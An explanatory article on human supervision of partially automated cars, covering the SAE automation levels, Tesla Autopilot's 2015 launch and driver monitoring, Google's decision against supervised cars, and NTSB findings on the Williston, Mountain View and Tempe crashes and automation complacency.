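# Human supervision of self-driving cars, from Tesla Autopilot in 2015 to the driverless taxis of 2026

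## What a human supervisor does in an automated car

A car with partial driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, while a person in the driver's seat remains responsible for the driving. For much of a journey that person has little to do with their hands or feet, but they must watch the road and correct the car at once when it makes a mistake. Tesla began selling its system, Autopilot, in October 2015, and BMW, Ford and other makers now sell their own. A few companies, including Alphabet's Waymo, run taxis in some cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

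Most of the terms for telling these cars apart come from J3016, a document first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dates from September 2026. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a human could). J3016 defines terms and is not a safety standard, so a car cannot pass or fail it.

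### The parts of the driving task

The levels are based on a division of driving into parts. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), lists six: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It does not count choosing a destination or deciding when to leave as part of the driving task.

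For most purposes, it is enough to divide driving into two groups of tasks. The first is steering and speed control, the continuous small adjustments that keep a car in its lane and at a proper distance from the car ahead. The second is watching for and responding to events, which includes recognising that a shape ahead is a pedestrian or that the lane is about to close. A system can be good at steering and speed control and still miss many events.

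Another function is needed only when something goes wrong, for example when a sensor fails or the car is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for. SAE International calls this function the fallback. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. A system that can handle an entire motorway journey in normal running may still need a human to perform the fallback when its radar fails.

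The table shows who does each part while the automation is switched on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited conditions |
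| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front while the driver steers, is a typical Level 1 feature. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's job. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, records no Level 5 system as of early 2026.

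The boundaries between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4 matter most for supervision. At Level 3 the system takes over the watching from the person, and at Level 4 it also takes over the fallback role, so the person becomes a passenger. The new one-line descriptions in the 2026 edition show this more clearly than the old names ("partial", "conditional" and "high" automation). At Level 2 the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. At Level 3 a human has to drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction, and at Level 4 the system needs no human driving to keep the risk down. SAE International cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions.

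A Level 3 user does not have to monitor the driving, but must be awake, in a position to drive and able to react to an alert. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which a person can do without having monitored the phone. A Level 2 driver must keep watch and act without waiting for an alert.

### Operating conditions

Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 works only under the conditions it was designed for. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and particular places. One feature might work only on motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

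An automation level means little without the limits on where and when the system is designed to operate. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep everything else out of the way. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build, despite its lower number. A maker may also set narrow limits for commercial reasons, such as revenue or how much risk it will accept, when the technology could do more.

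A Level 3 or Level 4 system must check that it is within its operating limits and engage only there, while at Level 2 the driver makes that judgement. Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, a page for customers in Jordan, describes Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as a feature for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no crossing traffic. Tesla tells owners not to use it where lane markings are faded or bends are very sharp. Under the SAE scheme, the driver has to recognise such a road and switch the feature off.

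### A stopped lorry at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a lorry has stopped across the lane. The road, the weather and the speed are all within the approaching car's operating conditions, but the car's system does not detect the lorry, so it sounds no alert.

At Level 2 the driver should notice the lorry and must brake or steer around it. SAE International assumes that a Level 2 feature will fail to recognise some events, which is why a driver has to watch. It does not class such a miss as a system failure, because its definition excludes passing lapses caused by the inherent limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 design. The maker has promised help with steering and speed, but not that the car will see the lorry. Tesla states that its features are for a fully attentive driver who has their hands on the wheel and is ready to take over at any moment, and that they "do not make the vehicle autonomous". Before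 switching them on, the driver has to agree to keep control of the car and responsibility for it. Tesla's cars also have automatic emergency braking, which may stop the car in time, but the company warns that its active safety features cannot respond in every situation.

At Level 3, the system is responsible for noticing the lorry and responding to it, and the person may read. They have to respond only to an alert or to a fault that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre dragging the car to one side. An undetected lorry produces neither, so the person has no duty to be looking and would brake in time only by luck. The maker has promised that the system performs the whole driving task within its operating conditions, and a system that misses the lorry in those conditions has failed to do so.

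If the Level 3 system detects the lorry but cannot find a way past, it issues what SAE International calls a request to intervene. It keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person puts down the book, looks at the road and takes the wheel. This arrangement suits problems that the system can recognise.

At Level 4 the maker has promised that the system will handle the fallback as well as the driving, so the system should notice a problem and must also act on it. Anyone in the car is a passenger and may be asleep. This matters when the system has detected a lorry it cannot pass, because the car has to reach a safe stop without anyone's help. It makes no difference if the system has not detected the lorry, because a fallback starts only when the system recognises that something is wrong. The same is true of remote assistance, in which distant staff advise a driverless car that has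 met a situation it cannot manage.

Of the three arrangements, only Level 2 includes a person whose job is to catch errors that the system itself does not detect. This is the argument for human supervision, and it holds only while the person is watching. A Level 4 maker gives up this check and has to make errors like the undetected lorry rare enough by other means.

### Levels as statements of intent

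A system's level describes what the maker designed it to do and what the maker expects of the person, not how often it makes errors such as missing a lorry. SAE International says that makers assign the levels and that no complete set of tests could establish one from outside. One system could be at Level 2 and another at Level 4 even if they made the same errors at the same rate, because the maker of the first tells its customers to watch the road and the maker of the second does not. A very capable system can stay at Level 2 for as long as its maker wants a driver to supervise it.

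A company developing a Level 4 taxi usually begins with an employee on board to stop or correct the car. This employee, called a safety driver when in the driver's seat, does much the same work as the owner of a Level 2 car. SAE International still classifies the feature as Level 4 during testing, because the maker intends it to run eventually without supervision. A car with a "Level 4 system" may therefore still have a human supervising it.

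A person's conduct does not change the level of automation. A Level 3 user who improperly falls asleep is still, by definition, the person who must take over. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver, even while they are neglecting it".

A level describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can move between levels in a single trip. It might run at Level 2 on a fast motorway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in a car park. SAE International says a higher level does not mean better or more sophisticated technology, and it rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. The industry nonetheless uses intermediate labels. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) uses "Level 2+", and notes the variant "L2++", for advanced systems that still leave responsibility with the driver. Under J3016, these are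 all Level 2. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a journal article by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), covers the scheme's evolution, its critics and its future.

Defining levels by intent makes clear which tasks fall to the driver and which to the car, and a driver needs to know this before setting off. It is much less useful for judging how well a car drives, which requires evidence from the road.

### Hands, eyes and interventions

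At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road even if the system allows hands-free driving. Some Level 2 systems don't allow it. Tesla, for example, tells drivers on its page for Jordan to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. A popular shorthand, which Kommersant repeats, is therefore misleading when it labels Level 2 "hands off", Level 3 "eyes off" and Level 4 "mind off". Level 3 systems do let the driver look away from the road, and a few makers, including Mercedes-Benz and BMW, have sold them for limited conditions.

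A system that requires the driver to watch the road can feel the same from the driver's seat as one that doesn't, since in both the wheel turns by itself and the driver's hands are in their lap. Makers of hands-free systems therefore add driver monitoring, which uses sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention and warnings to alert them if they aren't. According to S&P Global, the international rules for advanced Level 2 systems allow the driver to let go of the wheel on the highway, but the driver remains responsible and is constantly monitored.

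SAE International accepts that drivers can monitor the road adequately while glancing at mirrors, signs and the radio, as they do in ordinary cars. A driver supervising an automated system also has to monitor the system itself. If the cruise control lets the gap to the car ahead shrink in a bend, the driver has to notice and brake.

An intervention is when a person takes over from the system or corrects it because it was doing something wrong or was about to, such as when a driver brakes in a bend that the car has entered too fast. A takeover is any time a person resumes driving, whether or not the car asked them to. Many takeovers are not interventions, such as when a driver takes the wheel because the motorway exit is coming up. Counts of interventions include only the errors that a person caught in time, so a low count can mean either that the system rarely makes errors or that the person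 was often not watching.

### How supervision can end, and how to date it

Supervision can end in two ways. In the first, the maker takes over responsibility by declaring that the system performs the whole driving task within certain conditions and that the person no longer has to watch. This formally moves the feature from Level 2 to Level 3 or 4. J3016 covers technical roles, not legal ones, but S&P Global treats liability as the dividing line between the levels, with the manufacturer liable from Level 3 upwards. A maker therefore has a reason to stay at Level 2 regardless of how well its cars drive. Tesla says that going further depends on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, demonstrated over billions of miles, and on approval from regulators.

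Human supervision can end for only part of a trip. For example, a carmaker might accept responsibility for the driving in slow motorway traffic and hand it back to the driver when the jam clears.

A driver may also stop watching the road while remaining responsible for the car. This happens without any announcement from the manufacturer or change in the car's automation level. The driver has come to trust the car, is bored, or has picked up a phone. If a lorry is then blocking the lane, no one is supervising the car. A good system may make this lapse in attention more likely, since a driver who has not had to intervene for months has little to remind them why they are watching.

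How long people have supervised automated cars depends on where the count begins. Ordinary drivers have supervised Autopilot since it was first sold to the public in October 2015. The count could also begin with the first driverless ride, a trip on public roads with nobody in the car driving or supervising. It would then measure how long supervision has continued since a car first managed without it. A single ride proves little, though, because a company can choose the route, the hour and the weather.

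The first driverless service open to the public is a stricter starting point, because the company has to run cars without a driver every day, on trips its customers choose, and bear the consequences when a ride goes wrong. According to Kommersant, Waymo became the first company to offer such a service in 2020. By that measure, people have continued to supervise privately owned cars for about six years since the first commercial alternative appeared, though that alternative exists only where a taxi company has chosen to run it.

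## 2009 to 2015: Google rejects the supervised car and Tesla sells one

Google had been working on self-driving cars for six years when Tesla released Autopilot. X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, dates the project's first prototype, a Toyota Prius, to 2009 and its Lexus SUVs to 2012. By then the software drove well enough on motorways for Google to run a small trial of supervised driving to see whether people outside the engineering team would find it useful. Because of the results, Google decided not to sell a car that needed supervision.

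### Google's trial with its own commuters

In the autumn of 2012 Google lent Lexus cars to staff volunteers for the motorway part of their commute. The main account of the trial is Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project. Each volunteer drove to the motorway, merged by hand, settled into a lane and switched on Google's driving system. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew a camera was filming them. In SAE terms, they were supervising a Level 2 system.

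The volunteers all reported a less stressful and less tiring commute, and one woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But some stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Footage that Waymo released in 2017 showed people napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at 56 mph, according to The Truth About Cars' *Is Human Involvement a Liability When It Comes to Autonomous Driving?* (2017). Jalopnik reported that the trial lasted only a few weeks. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said that Google shut the project down after an employee fell asleep at around 55 mph, Business Insider reported. Krafcik said the plan changed in 2013.

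Google concluded that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. Krafcik also concluded that improving a driver-assistance system makes people more likely to trust it too much. If so, better engineering would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

Google also considered how to keep drivers engaged enough to take control when needed, which engineers call the handoff problem. It cited a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another study, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, some participants took up to 17 seconds to take over after an alert. A car at 65 mph covers about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds. Even then, a driver who has just looked up may not understand the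 traffic well enough to choose the right action. If the car failed to detect a hazard, such as a stopped lorry, it would not alert the driver at all.

So Google decided to build cars that could complete a whole journey without human intervention, partly because it also wanted to carry people who cannot drive. In *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (2015), Urmson, the project's director, described the goal as a vehicle that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving".

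The trial is weak evidence for such a large decision. Google did not report how many volunteers took part or how often they looked away, so a few striking cases cannot establish a rate. Google also published its reasons in October 2015, the month Tesla released Autopilot, when it had an interest in explaining why its own product was still years away. The cases do show that instructions, a signed promise and a camera did not keep every volunteer watching, even for a few weeks.

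Google already had a supervised motorway system by 2013, but set it aside for a driverless technology that, Fortune (2015) reported, it hoped to commercialise by 2020. Understanding AI, a newsletter, argues that a supervised motorway system is fairly easy to build, while removing the driver is very difficult.

### Tesla's launch

Tesla installed the hardware for Autopilot before it released the software. In October 2014 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that Model S cars coming off the production line already had the equipment for what he called "autopilot" (Fortune, 2014). On 14 October 2015 Tesla released version 7.0 of its software, which the cars downloaded wirelessly. Owners who had not already bought a technology package paid $2,500 to use Autopilot.

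Musk said that Tesla had shipped 60,000 cars with the hardware for Autopilot (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *These are Tesla’s new autopilot features*). Some of the owners had not paid for the feature, so fewer people could use it at first. Musk also said that about 50 of Tesla's 14,000 employees worked solely on Autopilot.

Other makers already sold cars that could help steer within a lane. CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015) called Autopilot a variation on technology in the Mercedes S-Class and the latest Audi A4. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands’ with autopilot software* made a similar comparison, but described Tesla as going further by letting the car change lanes when the driver used the indicator.

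Autopilot differed more in how people could use it and how they got it. It could steer for minutes at a time without the driver touching the wheel. An owner who had bought a car in late 2014 received it a year later without visiting a garage, and Tesla could change its limits the same way. Musk called the software a "beta", meaning a version that users try before it is finished. A small group of testers had used it for several weeks before Tesla offered it to paying customers on public roads.

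### How the first Autopilot worked

The car had a camera near the rear-view mirror, a radar under the nose and 12 ultrasonic sensors that could detect objects up to 16 feet away in any direction. It also used satellite positioning and detailed maps. The camera system relied on the EyeQ3, an image-processing chip from Mobileye.

Autopilot combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's version of adaptive cruise control, used the camera and radar to detect a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane. It braked to follow that vehicle, then returned to the driver's set speed once the way was clear. Autosteer used the camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors to detect the lane markings and any vehicle directly ahead, and turned the wheel to keep the car in the middle of the lane.

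NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report of an investigation into Autopilot and Tesla's automatic emergency braking, explains that the camera system's chip classified objects using a large collection of images of the rear ends of vehicles. This suited motorway traffic, where a driver mostly sees the backs of other cars, but the chip could be slow to recognise an unusual shape, or fail to recognise it.

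To start Autopilot, the driver had to be wearing a seat belt and first turn on cruise control, either above 18 mph or at a lower speed behind another vehicle. Autosteer then became available if the car could detect lane markings. Quartz pointed out at the launch that drivers still had to check behind them when changing lanes, because the system did not account for fast cars approaching in the next lane.

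Autopilot checked for the driver's hands by measuring small twisting forces on the steering wheel. The weight of a person's hands was enough to register. It had no sensor to check where the driver was looking. If the car detected no hands for long enough, it displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. According to NHTSA, a chime followed 15 seconds later, and a louder one 10 seconds after that. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed to a stop in its lane and switched on its hazard lights.

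The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States and can only recommend changes, documented how long the first message took to appear in version 7.1, the update that followed in January 2016. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a driver travelling above 45 mph could go between one and five minutes without touching the wheel before seeing the message. The wait was longer when the car was following another vehicle. At 65 mph, a car travels more than five miles in five minutes. After a warning, the driver could touch the wheel and restart the sequence, as often as they liked.

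Hands on the wheel are also weak evidence of attention. Autopilot would treat a driver as engaged if they rested a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and it would eventually warn a driver who was watching the road closely with both hands in their lap.

### What Tesla told drivers, and why it went ahead

Tesla gave drivers strict written instructions to keep their hands on the wheel and "remain engaged and aware", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Tesla Model S cars can now drive and park themselves*. Its launch announcement compared Autopilot to the systems that airline pilots use in clear conditions, and said that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car". Drivers had to accept an agreement before enabling Autosteer, and a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel appeared each time they activated it. The 2016 owner's manual limited Autosteer to highways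 and other roads that drivers enter and exit by ramps, and warned against using it on city streets or in construction zones.

Musk's remarks were looser than the written rule. GPS World's *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot* quotes him as "advising" drivers to keep their hands on the wheel "at this early stage". He also said that people would not need to do so in the long term, and that steering wheels and pedals would eventually disappear. If a driver let go of the wheel, the car would keep going for some time without a warning, which made it easy to treat the rule as a formality.

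NHTSA later ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered, and learned that the company's engineers had allowed for drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. Google recognised much the same danger and chose to remove the driver's role, but Tesla judged that it could manage the danger with warnings and checks on the steering wheel.

Tesla had reasonable grounds for its choice. Autopilot immediately took over some of the most tedious parts of driving, and Google's volunteers had confirmed that people valued this. A person in the driver's seat could also catch errors in a system that was far from ready to drive alone. Musk expected the cars on the road to improve the product. Tesla used data from them to build precise maps, and he said that the system would learn as people used it. He thought Tesla's cars could have full autonomy in maybe three years,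 and that regulators would approve it once data showed that autonomous cars were safer. On that timetable, owners would have had to supervise only until about 2018, but Tesla missed that date and later ones.

This case has a weakness, because owners have to supervise Autopilot reliably from the first day, even if it improves later. More driving data could help Autopilot recognise more vehicles, but it would not make an owner watch the road.

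### The videos and version 7.1

Within days of the launch, videos of near misses and other errors appeared online. Teslarati reported that some showed drivers misusing the system, including performing stunts while Autosteer was on. Musk soon warned that Tesla would add constraints to stop people from doing "crazy things".

In January 2016, Tesla announced in its *Model S Software Release Notes v7.1* (2016) that it was restricting Autosteer on residential roads and on roads without a central divider. Drivers could still use it there, but at no more than 5 mph above the speed limit. If the driver had set a higher speed, the car would slow down on entering such a road. If the system could not determine the speed limit, it held the car to 45 mph.

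This was a modest change. NHTSA noted in 2017 that drivers could still switch Autopilot on anywhere. The NTSB found that it would still run at 65 mph on State Road 24 in Florida, a two-lane road with no central divider and a 60 mph limit. Tesla's manual advised against using Autopilot on such a road, but the software did not prevent it.

Version 7.1 also gave no hands-off warning at 45 mph or below unless the car went round a sufficiently sharp bend. On a straight residential street with a 30 mph limit, the new rule would hold the car to 35 mph, so a driver could let go of the wheel indefinitely without a reminder. Children and cyclists were more likely to appear on these roads, and Tesla said that people should not use Autosteer there at all.

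### A ride in Austin with nobody at the controls

On 20 October 2015, six days after the Autopilot launch, Google sent a car with no driver through residential streets in Austin, Texas (Waymo, 2023). Waymo calls it the world's first such ride. The passenger was Steve Mahan, the legally blind former director of a centre for blind people in California, who travelled alone from a park to a doctor's office. The car, a small prototype called Firefly, had no steering wheel or pedals, so he could not have taken over the driving.

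Mahan had first ridden in Google's Prius in 2012, with a test driver beside him and a police escort, and rode again in 2014 in a closed car park. Bailiwick Express (2016) reports that Google then spent six months analysing its technology before it allowed the Austin trip. In Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), an engineer who watched from the pavement described how the car handled four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a pushchair and left turns across oncoming traffic.

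These streets were more complicated than a motorway, but Firefly's top speed was only 25 mph (Waymo, 2020). A car of the same weight has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph. Google had therefore removed the driver at speeds where mistakes were likely to do less harm. Autopilot could run at up to 90 mph on some roads and relied on its driver to prevent mistakes.

The company did not disclose the ride until December 2016, when it announced that the project would become a business called Waymo, as KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) reported. In the meantime, its cars had driven another million miles in four states with test drivers on board. Google had decided against having customers supervise its cars, but it still needed trained staff to do so.

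## 2016 to 2020: the first deaths and what drivers do when told to watch

Less than seven months after Tesla released Autopilot, a driver died in a crash while Autopilot was steering. In March 2018, another Tesla driver and a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car died five days apart. US investigators reconstructed the last seconds of all three crashes, largely from data stored in the cars, and concluded that a person watching the road would probably have had time to act.

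### Williston: a lorry the car did not detect

On 7 May 2016 a 40-year-old man was travelling east in a Model S near Williston, Florida, on a divided highway with side roads. Autopilot was on, and the car was doing 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. An articulated lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof, then continued for about 280 metres. The car's driver died.

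It was daylight, the road was dry and the sun was behind the car. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other from about 345 metres, which gave them up to 10.4 seconds to react. The Tesla driver may have had less, since the lorry became a hazard only when it began to turn. He did not brake or steer. His last recorded input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph.

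The car's records contain no sign that its camera and radar ever identified the lorry. Tesla had designed the collision warning and automatic braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, but the lorry was crossing the car's path, so Autopilot held its speed and the car gave no warning. NHTSA opened a defect inquiry covering 43,781 Teslas and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. None of the carmakers it consulted had designed their automatic braking for crossing traffic either. In regulatory terms, the system had worked as intended and the driver was responsible for noticing the lorry.

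Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The NTSB found that the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times during those 37 minutes, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The message telling him to hold the wheel also appeared seven times. Six times the warning escalated to a first chime, but it never reached the second. He evidently noticed the warnings and did enough to clear them.

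The NTSB gave the main causes as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to "overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. Investigators could not establish what he was doing instead of watching, but they found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, though crash damage left the examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive.

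### Mountain View: an error the driver had already caught

On 23 March 2018 a 38-year-old software engineer was driving his Model X to work at Apple, on a motorway through Mountain View, California. An exit lane split off to the left ahead of him. A gore, a paved triangle that traffic is not supposed to enter, separated that lane from his and ended at a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the last ten seconds before the crash.

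| Seconds before impact | Distance to the barrier's crash cushion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 171 metres | The car follows another vehicle about 25 metres ahead, at 64 to 66 mph |
| 5.9 | 171 metres | Autosteer turns the car left, towards the gore; the car detects no hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 | 114 metres | The car is fully inside the gore and no longer detects a vehicle ahead, so cruise control accelerates from 62 mph towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph |
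| 0 | 0 | The car hits the cushion at 71 mph |

The driver did not brake or steer, and the car gave no warning. Its collision systems could recognise vehicles, but Tesla had not designed them to recognise a roadside barrier. The right-hand line of the gore had faded, and Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had either lost track of the lane or picked out a stronger line on the left. When investigators drove the route a few days later in similar light, they could easily see the lines.

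A strategy game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone, and in the last eleven and a half minutes before the crash the phone used data at a rate typical of online play. The logs are not proof that he was holding the phone, but the NTSB judged distraction by the game the most likely reason he did not act. It found that the probable cause of the crash was Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

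This man had kept his hands on the wheel far more than the driver in Williston. The car could measure attention only by detecting hands on the wheel, and it detected his for about two-thirds of the time Autopilot was on, so by that measure he was fairly attentive. He received two visual warnings and one chime early in the trip, then none in the last 15 minutes, because the software at the time allowed him three minutes without touching the wheel.

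He also knew about the fault. Family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards that gore many times. The NTSB identified two probable cases in the car's records, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The same game was running on his phone during that commute and on each of the next four days, including the day he died.

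He trusted Autopilot enough to go on playing even after he had caught a dangerous error and understood it. Successful corrections may even have reassured him that he could deal with the next one.

Unassisted drivers also had trouble at this spot. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had entered the gore and hit the cushion at more than 75 mph. Its driver survived because the cushion absorbed the impact. California had not yet replaced the cushion when the Tesla crashed, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have lived if it had been working.

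### Tempe: a professional supervisor

Uber's crash on 18 March 2018 is a harder test of supervision because the person in the seat was an employee whose job was to watch. The car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental system Uber was developing for use without a driver. Just before ten at night, it was on its second lap of an established test route in Tempe, Arizona, and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

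The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a cyclist. It tracked her the whole time but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By then it could not avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, leaving the operator to handle the emergency.

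The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, which lay near the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator looked away at almost the moment the system first detected Herzberg, and looked back when the car could no longer stop in time. At 39 mph, the car covered about 20 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, while hard braking from that speed takes roughly 22 metres even with no reaction time. A driver who was watching the road could have used most of the 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

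Uber had removed several safeguards that might have caught her lapse. It had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, without fully replacing them. Less than five months earlier, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported, while General Motors' subsidiary Cruise used two. A camera recorded the operator throughout, but the company rarely reviewed the footage.

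The NTSB's finding of probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

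Afterwards Uber put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Fortune reported that Uber also told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That would have been ample time, but the engineers had already studied this crash in detail, so the claim is little evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

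### Repeats of the same failure

The NTSB investigated two other crashes that happened with Autopilot on. In January 2018, a Model S was following another car near Los Angeles when that car changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. With the lane apparently clear, the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. The collision warning sounded about half a second before impact. The driver reported no injuries. In March 2019, a Model 3 drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway at Delray Beach in Florida. The Tesla's driver was killed in much the same way as the first man nearly three years before.

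All four Tesla drivers responded late or not at all to something in plain view. But they are a biased sample, because the NTSB investigates crashes and so almost never sees drivers who look up and brake in time. The two corrections in Mountain View came to light only because the driver did not make a third and the car crashed. Crash reports can explain how supervision fails, but measuring how often it fails requires studies of drivers who do not crash.

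Distraction is also common in ordinary cars. A US survey cited by the NTSB found that nearly 10% of drivers were using a phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018. But a driver who reads a message in an ordinary car soon drifts or gets too close to the car ahead, and has to look up. Autopilot corrects these small errors, so the driver can keep reading until the car meets something it cannot handle.

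### The ironies of automation

Psychologists had described this problem long before cars had Autosteer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined people who supervised automated factories and power plants. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But they leave the operator with whatever they did not know how to automate, which in practice means watching for trouble and taking over when it comes.

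Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring a system and taking over from it. Skills fade without practice, so operators who rarely control the plant by hand do it clumsily. Yet they have to take over when conditions are abnormal, which requires more skill than usual. An operator who has only been watching must also work out, after the alarm, what the process has been doing and where it is heading, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limits. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most investment in training their operators.

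Much of this applies to cars, including the need to rebuild a picture of the situation before acting. Drivers are worse placed than plant operators because they may have seconds to respond rather than minutes, and they get no training beyond the manual and a few messages on a screen. Loss of driving skill is probably less of a problem in the short run, since most owners have driven for years and still drive by hand part of the time.

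### Vigilance and trust

Bainbridge drew on wartime research into why radar operators missed submarines. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small regular steps. Now and then it took a double step, which they had to report. Their detection rate fell noticeably within the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Later experiments found the same decline in many kinds of monitoring, and psychologists call it the vigilance decrement.

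A driver's view is far more varied than Mackworth's dial, which should make it easier to keep looking. The timing of the crashes also suggests that fading vigilance was not the whole cause. Uber's operator was streaming her programme for the entire trip, and the driver in Mountain View had his game running on a commute of less than half an hour. Both were acting, by decision or habit, as though the car did not need them for now, rather than trying to watch and gradually failing.

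Trust explains this better. The NTSB cites experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), among others, for the finding that people grow complacent about a system that performs consistently for long periods. Volunteers in those experiments did several tasks at once in a simulated cockpit, including checking an automated monitor. They caught far more of its failures when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. Volunteers who had only the automation to watch did well, which suggests that complacency depends partly on having something else to do, as a driver with a phone does.

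From the driver's point of view, this makes sense. Watching the road closely for a hundred uneventful miles takes effort and brings no benefit. Each further mile is real evidence that the system works, but it is weak evidence about events that happen once in tens of thousands of miles. A driver can learn from experience that Autopilot follows lane markings well without ever encountering a lorry across the road.

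### What drivers did over weeks and months

*Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021) describes how drivers' trust in automation developed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twenty volunteers each drove a loaned car for a month while cameras recorded what they did. Ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten had a Volvo S90 that could also steer within its lane.

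At first, the Volvo's steering assistance made little difference to the drivers' engagement. After a month of using it, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving without assistance. The group had only ten drivers, and taking both hands off the wheel does not prove that a driver has stopped paying attention. But the same drivers changed over a few weeks, so differences between Volvo buyers and other people cannot explain the change.

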